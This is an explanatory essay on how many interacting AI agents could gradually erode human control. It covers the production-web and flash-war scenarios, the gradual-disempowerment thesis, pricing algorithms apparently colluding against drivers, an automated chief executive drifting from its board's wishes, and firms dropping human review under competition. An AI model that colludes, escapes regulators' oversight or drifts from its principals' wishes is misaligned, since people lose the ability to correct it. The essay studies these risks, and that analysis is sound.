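# How failures of coordination among many AI systems could cost humans control

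## How control could be lost without any one AI system taking it

People lose control of AI when they can no longer steer or reverse what AI systems do. In the best-known scenario, a single very capable system turns against its makers. In another, firms and governments hand decisions to AI one at a time, mostly for sensible reasons. The AI systems increasingly act on one another's outputs, and eventually people cannot change course, although no person or machine set out to take control from them. This is slow loss of control, a gradual decline in people's ability to steer or reverse what large systems do, with no single moment of takeover. Researchers disagree about how likely it is, and some doubt that it is a separate problem.

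### Firms whose agents deal with one another

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as buying, negotiating, or writing and running code, with little step-by-step instruction. By late 2026 a business could hand such agents much of its ordinary dealings with other businesses. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes a Mastercard demonstration in which the maker of a granola bar gives her agent $400 for a social media campaign. The agent takes minutes to buy the images, music, script and advertising space, which would have taken her hours.

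Freight companies are also handing work to AI agents. Flexport now lets its clients' agents search rates and book cargo without anyone opening its platform, according to the company announcement in Newsroom America's *Flexport Opens Its Freight Platform to AI Agents With MCP* (2026). At C.H. Robinson, agents have cut the time it takes to quote a price from days to minutes, according to ITLN's *C.H. Robinson deploys AI agents to accelerate global freight routing* (2026). Walmart had already begun automating negotiations with suppliers in 2021, using software from a company called Pactum, Gizmodo reported. Pactum claimed in Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* that the software had dealt with 2,000 suppliers at once, "something no human buyer can do".

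These pieces could combine into a chain like the following, which is invented, though most of its links have real counterparts. The granola campaign works and orders jump. The snack maker's purchasing agent asks an oat supplier for double the usual volume. The supplier's agent has received three similar requests that hour, so it raises its price. The new price is still within the purchasing agent's limit, so the agent accepts and books freight. The freight company's agent detects the extra demand on that route and raises its rates. Other shippers' agents respond by booking early, which pushes the rates up again. After forty minutes, an employee at each firm has a log, or a summary of one, and every log looks fine. Nobody can see the whole chain, and by the time somebody pieces it together, the firms have signed the contracts.

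A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents, perhaps with different makers and owners, whose actions affect one another. The nearest thing to a controlled trial of a market run this way is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which agents haggled over the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, without human approval once trading began. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the deals equally fair whichever model had made them. The participants were colleagues trading items such as snowboards and ping-pong balls, and Anthropic does not recommend running agents this way in the real world. The result still matters for slow loss of control,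 because a person who cannot tell that an agent is serving them badly has no reason to step in.

The best figures from outside the laboratory concern small payments. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a count by Chainalysis, a firm that analyses blockchain records, of payments made through one system that lets software buy data, computing power and other online services without asking a person to approve each purchase. The system had handled about 1,500 payments in total by mid-2025 and more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. The median time between someone first funding an agent's wallet and the agent's first payment fell from 73 days to 18 minutes. The count is evidence of how often agents now spend money unsupervised, but it is little evidence of how much money they control, because more than 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents.

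### Sudden and slow loss of control

The granola chain could go badly wrong in at least two ways. The freight company's agent could be hostile, secretly pursuing a goal its owner never gave it and using its access to other firms' systems to put itself beyond anyone's control. Or every agent could be doing its job, but the firms could depend on the chain so heavily that stopping it would do any of them too much harm.

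Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, makes the same distinction. In sudden loss of control, a single AI agent competently takes actions that end in catastrophe. Gradual loss of control is unintentional, involves many agents and has no single defining event. Developers can prevent the sudden kind by not building the hostile system. But gradual loss starts with AI that is good at many kinds of work, which is mostly what people want, so Chin places most of the remedies later, in how society adopts the technology.

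Chin offers the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a precedent for the slow kind of loss of control, which seems an odd choice because the crash was over in less than half an hour. One very large sell order, followed by selling from high-frequency trading algorithms, sent US share indices down and erased almost $1 trillion of market value before prices rebounded. The slow part was the earlier shift to machine trading, which took years. The crash does show that automated systems can produce a result none of their owners chose. It is much weaker evidence that people cannot regain control afterwards, because in 2010 they never lost it for long.

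Much of the disagreement concerns intent alignment, which an AI system has when it tries to do what its user or owner wants. The hostile freight agent lacks it, but in the other case every agent has it and the owners still lose control of the chain. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning each agent with its own principal (the person or firm it acts for) is not enough to prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) add in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that a system may not behave well even when each of its parts does.

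The obvious safeguard is a check-in, a point at which an automated system stops so that a person can review or correct its course. The snack maker could require a human buyer to approve any order above the usual volume. Darius and colleagues include a similar requirement in their definition of an intelligent agent, which must recognise when to hand control to a human. Designers can build check-ins, but each firm decides whether to keep them switched on, and competition may push it to turn them off.

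### Why two firms drop a safeguard both would rather keep

In a simple example, two competing firms, A and B, use AI agents to buy and sell. Each firm must decide whether to keep or drop human review of its agents' actions, which catches mistakes but takes time. The table gives each firm's payoff as profit in arbitrary units, with A's first.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
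| **A drops review** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both firms keep review, each earns 3. If only one drops it, that firm answers customers faster and takes business from its rival, so it earns 4 and the rival earns 1. If both drop it, neither is faster than the other and both suffer the mistakes that review would have caught, so each earns 2.

If B keeps review, A gets 3 by keeping it and 4 by dropping it. If B drops review, A gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. A does better by dropping review whatever B does, so dropping it is what game theorists call a dominant strategy. B faces the same choice, so both firms drop review and earn 2, although each would earn 3 if both kept it.

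That is a coordination failure, an outcome that no party can escape alone, even though all or most would prefer another they could reach together. The inability to escape alone matters most for control. Once both firms have dropped review, a firm that restores it alone lowers its payoff from 2 to 1. No AI system has misbehaved. If A's managers asked a perfectly intent-aligned agent which choice would earn the firm more, it would honestly answer that dropping review would.

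Economists call this structure the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it depends only on the order of the payoffs. That order is an assumption, and its most doubtful part is that dropping review alone (4) beats keeping it alongside a careful rival (3). Hammond and colleagues expect agents that act and adapt on their own to have a competitive advantage over systems with humans in the loop, which would support the assumption, but they forecast this advantage rather than measure it. In a business where one bad order can ruin the company, a firm that drops review alone might earn only 2.5. Keeping review would then be the best reply to a rival that keeps it, and the two firms could stay at 3 each for as long as each trusted the other to do the same.

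Even with the original payoffs, the game leaves out several things that real firms have:

- **Repetition.** The firms meet once in the game. Real competitors meet every quarter, and a firm that expects its rival to retaliate may decide that one good quarter isn't worth it.
- **Talk.** The firms could agree to keep review. A bare promise changes no number in the table, however, so each would still gain by breaking it unless the other had some way of checking.
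- **Law.** A fine of 1.5 for dropping review would cut the lone dropper's payoff from 4 to 2.5, and the payoff when both drop it from 2 to 0.5. Keeping review would then be better in every case. (Any fine above 1 does this.) It works only if the regulator can tell real review from an employee clicking "approve" all day.

The game also leaves out customers and the public. If unreviewed agents harm people outside the two firms, dropping review does more harm than the table shows, and neither firm counts the extra harm.

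Humans could lose control of an economy if check-ins were dropped thousands of times, not just once, across purchasing, lending, hiring and government, while the employees who once did the reviewing moved on and it became harder to bring the check-ins back.

### Three ways a group of agents can fail

The two-firm game is one item in a larger catalogue of multi-agent failures. Hammond and colleagues, more than forty authors in all, wrote the catalogue for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems. They sort the failures by whether we want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goals.

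*Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate despite shared goals. In one experiment, researchers trained one language model on American driving rules, which have cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, which in the experiment have cars pull to the left. Both models were meant to clear a path. Together they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the same models without this training. The models, versions of GPT-3.5, are now old, and the researchers expect such failures to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating.

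*Conflict* is a failure to cooperate because goals differ. In a hypothetical example, an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later where to eat. This serves one user well, but if everyone's assistant does it, nobody can find a table. The paper uses the word more broadly than ordinary speech does, to cover any outcome, among parties whose goals partly differ, that could be better for someone without being worse for anyone else. The two firms stuck at 2 each are therefore in "conflict", even if their managers are friends.

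*Collusion* is cooperation that harms others. Petrol stations in Germany began widely adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017. In markets with two competing stations, adoption raised margins by 28%. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted their pricing to collude at drivers' expense. We can't tell from margins alone how the software came to raise prices, but drivers paid more either way.

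Miscoordination is largely a lack of skill, so more capable agents should do it less. But conflict and collusion come from what the parties stand to gain, and more capable agents may be better at getting it.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also lists seven risk factors that can bring these failures about: private information, the way agents are connected in networks, selection pressures that favour undesirable behaviour, feedback loops, difficulty in making and trusting commitments, goals or abilities that appear only in the group, and security holes that open up when agents interact. The paper does not estimate how often these failures could occur, and its authors say that they almost entirely neglect the benefits of such systems. When the Cooperative AI Foundation announced the paper in February 2025, it acknowledged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged.

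### Where researchers part ways

Few people dispute that groups of agents can fail in these ways, but there are three main views on whether such failures could add up to a lasting loss of human control.

One view is that competition and interaction among AI systems are themselves the danger, so people could lose control even if every system did what its owner wanted. Examples include Andrew Critch's "production web" of automated companies and the "gradual disempowerment" thesis of Jan Kulveit and co-authors. A second view is that aligning each system would be enough, because capable and loyal AI advisers would help people foresee the trouble and escape it. A third is that having many competing AI systems keeps people in charge as long as courts, regulators and markets still work, since no system or group of systems can get far without others checking it.

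Four questions divide them:

1. Can competing firms and states slow down together, or does each have to keep pace with the least careful?
2. Will AI come to supply most of what decisions rest on, including the information people would need in order to notice a problem?
3. Do well-behaved systems add up to a well-behaved group?
4. Which rules would let people step in while stepping in still works?

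## The view that competition and interaction are themselves the danger

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, gave this view its best-known form in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). ("Multipolar" means that several parties hold power.) Critch tells short stories in which AI leads to human extinction and no single person, company or machine is to blame. He retells some of the stories with the roles changed so that readers will notice what stays the same.

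An agent-agnostic process reaches the same end whichever people, firms or machines carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. Whoever is in front chooses the route, and several people may take the lead along the way, but the group still arrives. It might be easier to keep one member away from the restaurant by persuading the whole group not to go than by persuading that person to leave the others.

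Critch suspects that some dangerous processes work like this, so that aligning one AI system or shutting down one company would not stop them, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society as a whole. The claim that it might be harder is a stretch, because persuading six friends to eat somewhere else is not much like reforming the world economy. The claim that it would not stop them has a better argument behind it, most of which comes from the stories.

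### The production web

The main story begins with competing technology companies selling a "management assistant" that reads a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can run their teams and even settle quarrels among staff. Firms start to automate management jobs, sometimes including the chief executive's. Those that hold back fall behind, which puts more pressure on the rest to automate.

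Automated firms answer faster and can handle more deals at once. Over time, those in materials, property, construction and utilities build up a small economy of trades among themselves, along with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can make almost anything. Eventually this group can operate with no input from any company outside it, and Critch calls it the production web. One member develops an "engineer assistant" that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced all their human workers with software and robots. (The workers get very generous retirement packages.)

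Regulators lose track of the firms at about this point. The firms find human-run banks too slow and switch to purely digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Lawyers struggle to bring a case, because antitrust law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are enjoying plentiful cheap goods. Even the firms' board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs, so nobody can switch them off. The firms then gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

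Critch retells the story twice with some of the steps changed.

| | Management first | Engineering first | Banks adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firms automate first** | Management | Software engineering | Management |
| **Firms automate next** | Engineering | Management | Engineering |
| **Banks** | Firms bypass them with digital currencies | Firms bypass them with digital currencies | Some banks automate and win the firms' business |
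| **Regulators** | Have no paper trail to audit | Have no paper trail to audit | Demand detailed reports, until countries with looser rules boom and others relax theirs |
| **End** | People cannot stop the firms | People cannot stop the firms | People cannot stop the firms |

The third version is the most useful because its institutions respond. Banks keep up by automating. Governments ask firms to explain how their spending will benefit society. Some citizens demand a shutdown, but governments find that it would require a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. For the story to end as it does, some actor, no matter which, must eventually outpace the regulators.

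In a fourth, much faster version, AI-run organisations launch, trade in a new digital currency, and by about the start of the second year are building factories that build more factories. Along the way, they run anonymous news sites that select favourable stories, and one organisation gives away solar-powered houses. Almost everyone is delighted, so governments are slow to act against the organisations.

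Critch suggests that readers who find the stories easy to imagine probably do so because the market forces in them are realistic. But how easily a story can be imagined is a poor test of its plausibility, because vivid detail makes a story feel more likely while making it less likely. His retellings are a better defence. If many different sequences of events lead to the same outcome, showing that one of them is improbable does little to show that the outcome is improbable.

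Each step still needs to be judged separately. Businesses have already taken the early ones, for example by using AI agents for freight and purchasing in 2026. Forming a group of firms that needs nothing from outsiders would be a far bigger step. Human extinction would be a further step, and people could permanently lose control without going extinct.

The stories also leave it unclear how much competition is to blame. Critch writes that each firm's goal is loosely to maximise production, but that its true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters, which the firms tuned during the early boom to yield productive business practices. Such software may not be intent-aligned, so a sceptic can read the production web as a story about ordinary misaligned AI that happens to involve many companies.

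Critch replies that both descriptions can be true, just as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. In one description, many agents each contribute to the outcome, so the natural remedy is to give every agent strong preferences against pushing humans aside. In the other, competitive pressure causes the outcome, so the natural remedy is to reduce that pressure and make dealings among firms more cooperative. He thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary, although the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has disputed how much the second is needed.

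### Competition as a control loop

A control loop keeps a system near a particular state by correcting departures from it. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on when a room gets too cold, so if someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer and the room stays about as warm as before. Critch argues that any robust agent-agnostic process probably has a control loop of some kind behind it, and that in the production web the loop is competition. Faster producers expand and slower ones shrink, so the trend continues even when a firm departs from it.

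To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a market has 100 equal-sized firms. Ten let their AI agents act without human review and grow by 12% a year, while the other ninety keep human review and grow by 2%. The first ten's share of the market rises from 10% to 22% after ten years and 42% after twenty.

Suppose that in year ten a regulator makes half the automated firms bring back review, and their growth slows to 2%, like that of the other firms. The automated share falls from 22% to 11%. It returns to 22% in a little under nine years, even though no firm changes its policy in that time. If the regulator had instead removed the growth advantage, perhaps with a tax on unreviewed transactions, the share would have stayed at 22%. Critch therefore treats the problem as one of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested parties produce a good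 result.

The gap between 12% and 2% depends on the same doubtful assumption as the two-firm game, that a firm gains by dropping review. Critch and most others who hold this view share that assumption. Critch also acknowledges policy research showing that competition has sometimes produced races to the top, or to the middle, on safety standards. He thinks some agent-agnostic processes are good, and he endorses a proposal for companies to compete at supplying regulation, in the hope that oversight would then improve as fast as the technology.

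### Why well-behaved agents can lose out

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026), by Ben Bariach, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, and Harry Law of the Cosmos Institute, applies similar reasoning to the agents themselves. It gives the example of a hundred fishing boats whose captains are told over the radio to turn back because someone has sighted whales. Ninety do, some because they don't want to hurt the animals and others because they fear a fine. The other ten carry on and come home with a full catch, while the ninety have nothing. The example suggests that fewer captains will turn back next time.

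With ninety boats in port, fish would be scarce that day, and the ten crews could probably charge more for theirs. This makes the example slightly stronger than it looks, because the incentive to behave badly grows as more boats behave well.

Bariach and Law expect AI agents to face the same choice without the restraints on fishing crews. A captain who ignores the warning may lose a licence or the respect of others in the harbour. Agents made by different companies have no shared norms or reputations yet, and no reliable enforcement. Bariach and Law compare this to the "state of nature" in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), in which people with no common power over them live in constant distrust. They use the term "unruly swarms" for populations of agents whose combined behaviour remains unpredictable even if each agent is aligned individually.

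Bariach and Law give two reasons for expecting such swarms. Agents that are each aligned may not be aligned as a group, and no real environment will contain only aligned agents. The second reason is easier to accept, because some people will deliberately build agents without ethical constraints, and a company that trains its own model carefully has no control over theirs. Bariach and Law still consider training safe agents essential, since an environment with more of them is likely to be safer, but they want equal investment in the conditions under which agents interact.

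The comparison with a lawless state of nature goes too far for agents that work for identifiable businesses. If the snack maker's purchasing agent breaks a contract, the oat supplier can sue the snack maker. The comparison fits better where nobody can tell who owns an agent, or where agents make deals much faster than a court can hear a case.

### Flash war

Critch thinks that dangerous processes can also arise outside markets. In his second kind of story, two countries each build AI that monitors the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In one version, both countries set their systems to retaliate automatically with everything they have. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In the other version, each country puts people in charge of reading the system's output, but has publicly instructed them to retaliate if they see an attack. When the system malfunctions,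 the people believe its output and start the war themselves.

The second version shows that checking in with a person adds little protection if that person sees only what the machine reports and has standing orders to act on it. Critch accepts that one could call either war an accident, and that more reliable detectors would make it less likely. But a faulty detector could not kill everyone by itself. The error led to war because the two countries were threatening each other.

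History gives some reason to doubt that the human and automatic versions are equivalent. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre, correctly judged that a satellite alert of incoming American missiles was false and did not report it as an attack. He used more discretion than his training and instructions gave him. A country that replaced him with software would have lost the chance of such a judgement, unless its engineers had built in a way to question the alert.

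The flash war scenario supports Critch's thesis better than the production web does in one respect. Neither country's AI has a bad goal, so misaligned objectives cannot explain the outcome. But the catastrophe is sudden, so the scenario is an example of an agent-agnostic process, not of slow loss of control. Critch notes that slower wars give people more opportunities to make peace.

### Institutions that needed people

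The production web concerns companies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) later extended the argument to culture and government in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and gave a different reason for expecting people to lose influence. They began by asking why large institutions serve people as well as they do.

Institutions have served people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people in order to function. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that didn't need people. AI could end that need by doing the work people now do. Voting and striking would then lose much of their force too, since a strike has no effect if nobody needs the workers.

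Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because she earns money through useful work, and because farmers, hauliers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, whether or not they care about her. If AI did most of the work, most people would no longer get money from wages, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want.

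Kulveit and colleagues expect several pressures in that direction besides the competition that Critch describes. Employers must follow minimum-wage and safety laws and pay social security contributions for human workers, but few such costs apply to AI. Companies can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Students and employers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which would make it more likely that AI does. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete. If the model is right, good wages in the early years would not show that workers will avoid a later collapse.

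People could own the AI companies, or governments could share out the proceeds, and *Gradual Disempowerment* allows for this. People might then stay rich in absolute terms while AI systems made a growing share of economic decisions, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities became unaffordable. Many people would happily accept relative disempowerment if they could be sure it would not lead to absolute disempowerment.

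**Culture.** Until now, ideas and customs have needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a lasting belief could be, though history suggests the limit was loose. AI systems can now write, recommend and summarise material. As they do more of this for one another, an idea could spread because machines pass it on easily, even if it harms people.

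The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the resulting text entered the training data of later models. Users could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies with a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that Sydney did little harm. It is also weak evidence for a culture without people, because most of the spreading was done by people who found Sydney fascinating.

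Governments have relied on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the work of the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that states built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing armies. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who might refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. AI could supply revenue and surveillance, and eventually replace soldiers. If it also came to draft and interpret the law, citizens might need an AI system to find out what the rules were.

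States funded by oil are the closest existing comparison. Political scientists call them rentier states because their income comes more from rents, such as oil revenue, than from taxing what citizens earn. Such a government has less need to bargain with its citizens, and people who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics. The government can also use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by AI profits to become less responsive to its citizens for the same reasons.

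The comparison may understate the danger, since AI could replace the human soldiers whom an oil state still has to keep content. But oil income does not determine a country's politics. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Similarly, a country whose courts and elections already work well when the AI money arrives may keep them.

### How decline in one place speeds decline in another

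*Gradual Disempowerment* gives several reasons to doubt that it would be enough for voters to ask the state to step in if the economy stopped serving people, or for public opinion to turn against the state if it failed them.

Institutions can influence each other in ways that harm people as well as help them. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies already have reasons to resist some kinds of regulation, and the richer they become, the more they can spend on resisting it. The favourable policies that result can make them even richer.

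Using one institution to repair another can also move the problem instead of solving it. Suppose that AI takes most jobs and the government responds by paying everyone an income from taxes on AI companies. People can buy food again, but they now depend on the government they used to fund, and it can threaten to stop the payments. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains more power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control over the government would help limit that power, but it would also make the government more vulnerable to the ways AI-made culture had shaped voters' opinions.

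The third reason is that the temptation to automate affects every institution at once. A company automates to save money, a ministry to work faster, and an army to keep up with a rival army.

The tobacco case can also support the opposite conclusion, since many governments did eventually restrict cigarettes and tax them heavily, against the wishes of a rich industry. The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* implies that they could do so because voters still mattered to them, and that AI might weaken voters' influence. This reply is consistent, but it means that past successes in correcting institutions are only limited evidence against the thesis. That makes the thesis hard to test before it is too late to act on the answer.

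Kulveit and colleagues do not say how likely this outcome is, but they quote a 2024 essay by Critch that gives his personal estimate. He put an additional 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control to artificial general intelligence in a way that leads to extinction, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. Kulveit and colleagues also write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient.

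Kulveit and colleagues argue more strongly that people might lose influence than that they could never get it back. According to Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a claim of permanent disempowerment has to establish that people hand over important decisions, that their real influence then erodes, and that every realistic way of restoring it finally disappears. Delegation proves only the first. A company that lets AI agents do its buying may still be able to replace them, and a parliament may still be able to repeal laws that AI drafted. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect such options to weaken, especially if AI replaces the police and the army. People who trust working institutions to keep correcting problems expect enough of these options to survive.

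### How experts rate the danger

Some researchers have asked experts about these risks because no experiment can show what will happen to a whole society. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 people from 37 countries who work on AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

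The list contained 24 risks, and each expert rated the severity of only those in which they claimed expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as usual, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

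Under business as usual, "competitive dynamics" scored 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest score with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). Their estimate fell to 7% when they assumed pragmatic efforts.

This large fall may mean that experts consider racing easier to restrain than other dangers. Saeri and colleagues warn that risks with high starting figures have more room to drop. But that can't fully explain the fall, because the figure for concentration of power started higher, at 18%, and fell only to 11%.

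"Multi-agent risks", which include conflict, collusion and cascading failures among AI systems, ranked outside the top five, so their average severity was at most 3.44. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from them at 5% or more even with pragmatic efforts, as they did for every risk on the list.

These figures show what a group of specialists believed in late 2025. Saeri and colleagues say the figures are not calibrated frequencies. The experts were not trained forecasters, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. Experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues, and each rated the dangers they had chosen to study.

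The questions don't match the thesis very closely either. The survey defined competitive dynamics as a race among AI developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems, so a snack maker that drops human review would not count. It counted a million deaths or the global collapse of democracy as a catastrophe, but also a financial loss of $100 billion, from which the world could recover. Five years is a short time for a slow process, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture security disasters than gradual social change. The scores are reasonable evidence that people who study AI races think them dangerous, but very little evidence about whether humans would lose control permanently.

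Some of the experts' written comments come closer to addressing that question. One expert feared that people would depend so heavily on a system of millions of interacting agents that they couldn't "just turn it off" when it misbehaved. Another thought that such systems mostly make other AI risks worse and are less of a danger in themselves. This expert also thought that transparency and proper controls on the AI systems in use could deal with much of the problem.

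## The view that aligning each system would be enough

Andrew Critch's main story is about the production web, a self-sufficient group of automated firms. In a 2021 comment on Critch's post, Paul Christiano objected that somebody still owns the firms. He accepted that competition would push firms to automate and produce as much as they could, but he didn't see why an automated firm would stop serving its shareholders if its AI was trying to serve them. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, had the same difficulty and read the story as ordinary misalignment in many companies at once.

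### Where an aligned firm's money goes

Christiano argues that competition explains how much firms produce and save, but not who gets to spend the proceeds. Suppose a perfectly intent-aligned AI runs an oat supplier with no human staff. It buys, sells and builds as fast as its rivals do, because serving shareholders doesn't require it to be slow. It reinvests nearly all its profit, because that makes the shareholders richer. An outsider could not tell it apart from a member of the production web until a shareholder asked for money and the aligned firm paid.

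He made the same point about other parts of the story. An aligned AI would work as hard to secure its owners' water and oxygen as to secure its own power supply. If board members could not tell whether their company was still serving people, an aligned chief executive would explain the situation to them, because it would want their help in avoiding a disaster.

Firms that spend anything on people may lose out to firms that don't, but Christiano thought this effect was real but extremely slow. If people save 99% of their income on average and one family saves only 95%, he estimated, the family's share of the world's wealth will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. Even this estimate looks too pessimistic. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved, the family's wealth multiplies by 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, while it spends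 5% of its income on itself, and its share falls by less than a third.

In the earlier example of a hundred competing firms, the outcome depends heavily on how much growth the careful firms, those with human review, give up. When they grew 2% a year and the firms without review grew 12%, the unreviewed firms' market share rose from 10% to 42% in twenty years. If the careful firms gave up only as much growth as Christiano's family does, they would grow about 11.5% a year, and the unreviewed share would reach just under 11%.

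Critch agreed that supporting people would require very few resources in the long run. He worried about the early years, when ignoring human values might give a firm or country a modest advantage that nobody thought worth regulating. He imagined two rival societies that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group devoted to efficiency becomes more influential and makes its society more productive, and the other society copies it to keep up. The production-minded parts of both societies then cooperate with each other better than the two societies as a whole do.

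Christiano asked for an example of that cooperation. An American widget maker that freely shared its methods with Chinese widget makers would lose business to one that sold its methods, and selling them would also be better for America. Critch replied that automated firms would be better at striking deals, so two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. That is possible, but this is the weakest part of Critch's case because it does not explain why the deals would leave out the shareholders.

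### The automated chief executive

Critch had a better answer to why the AI would not just warn the board. In his account, the AI does warn the board but is overruled. At first, the automated chief executive and the board meet regularly so the board can correct the AI's course. The board comes to see these meetings as slow and bureaucratic, and increasingly tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway.

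Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch notes that antitrust law could hinder one. This is the two-firm game again, with board meetings in place of human review. The AI has been honest and followed its instructions, and the people in charge have knowingly given up some control because their rivals were doing so.

Critch also objected to calling a system simply "aligned" or "misaligned". He treats alignment as a matter of degree, and thinks it unsafe to round a value very close to 1 up to 1. He pointed out that 1 to the power of a million is 1, but 0.9999 to the power of a million is practically zero.

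If an AI makes a million independent decisions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of going against its owner's interests, the chance that every decision goes the owner's way is 0.9999^1,000,000. This is about e^−100.005, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

But that is a very strict test. On average, 100 of the million decisions go wrong, and a company can usually survive 100 bad decisions if somebody notices them in time. The table shows what happens if the owner, or another AI system, catches and reverses some of the errors.

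| Errors caught in time | Average number left uncorrected | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | About 4 in 10⁴⁴ |
| 90% | 10 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If many firms run copies of the same model, one flaw could affect them all. In the extreme case, where the flaw spoils either all million decisions or none of them, the chance of no errors rises to 99.99%. But in the remaining 1 case in 10,000, every decision fails at once, and there may be no sound system left to detect the failure.

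Critch's number is a good reason not to round up, but we can't infer much about risk from it until we know how many errors get corrected. Check-ins are one of the main ways to correct errors, and in his story the boards are abandoning them. Critch considered that a sufficiently well-aligned system might tend to become better aligned over time, which would also correct errors, but he doubted that many systems would be close enough to perfect for this to happen.

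### Is a system that needs constant checking aligned?

Christiano replied that Critch's automated chief executive is just misaligned. It keeps the board happy with each decision while drifting further from what the board really wants, which he called "a paradigm example of being misaligned". He compared it to someone who takes your belongings and returns them only if you check every day.

The disagreement is partly about a word and partly a factual one about what the AI knows. Christiano thinks the systems in the story know they could do something much better for their owners and don't care. Critch seems to have in mind something more like a loyal manager who has not spoken to the owner for two years and has an outdated idea of what the owner wants. Such a manager could easily close the wrong factory. But any aligned AI would know without asking that shareholders want to stay alive. Critch's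 account therefore explains a gradual loss of influence better than it explains the extinction at the end of his story.

One commenter suggested that the real disagreement was over how much effort a check-in takes. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, the system was probably only slightly misaligned, as Critch says. If it takes a large fraction of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better. The commenter guessed that Christiano expects check-ins to get much harder as AI becomes more capable, whereas Critch expects them to stay fairly easy but become uneconomical anyway. Neither confirmed the guess, but framing the disagreement this way turns a dispute over definitions into one about something people could measure.

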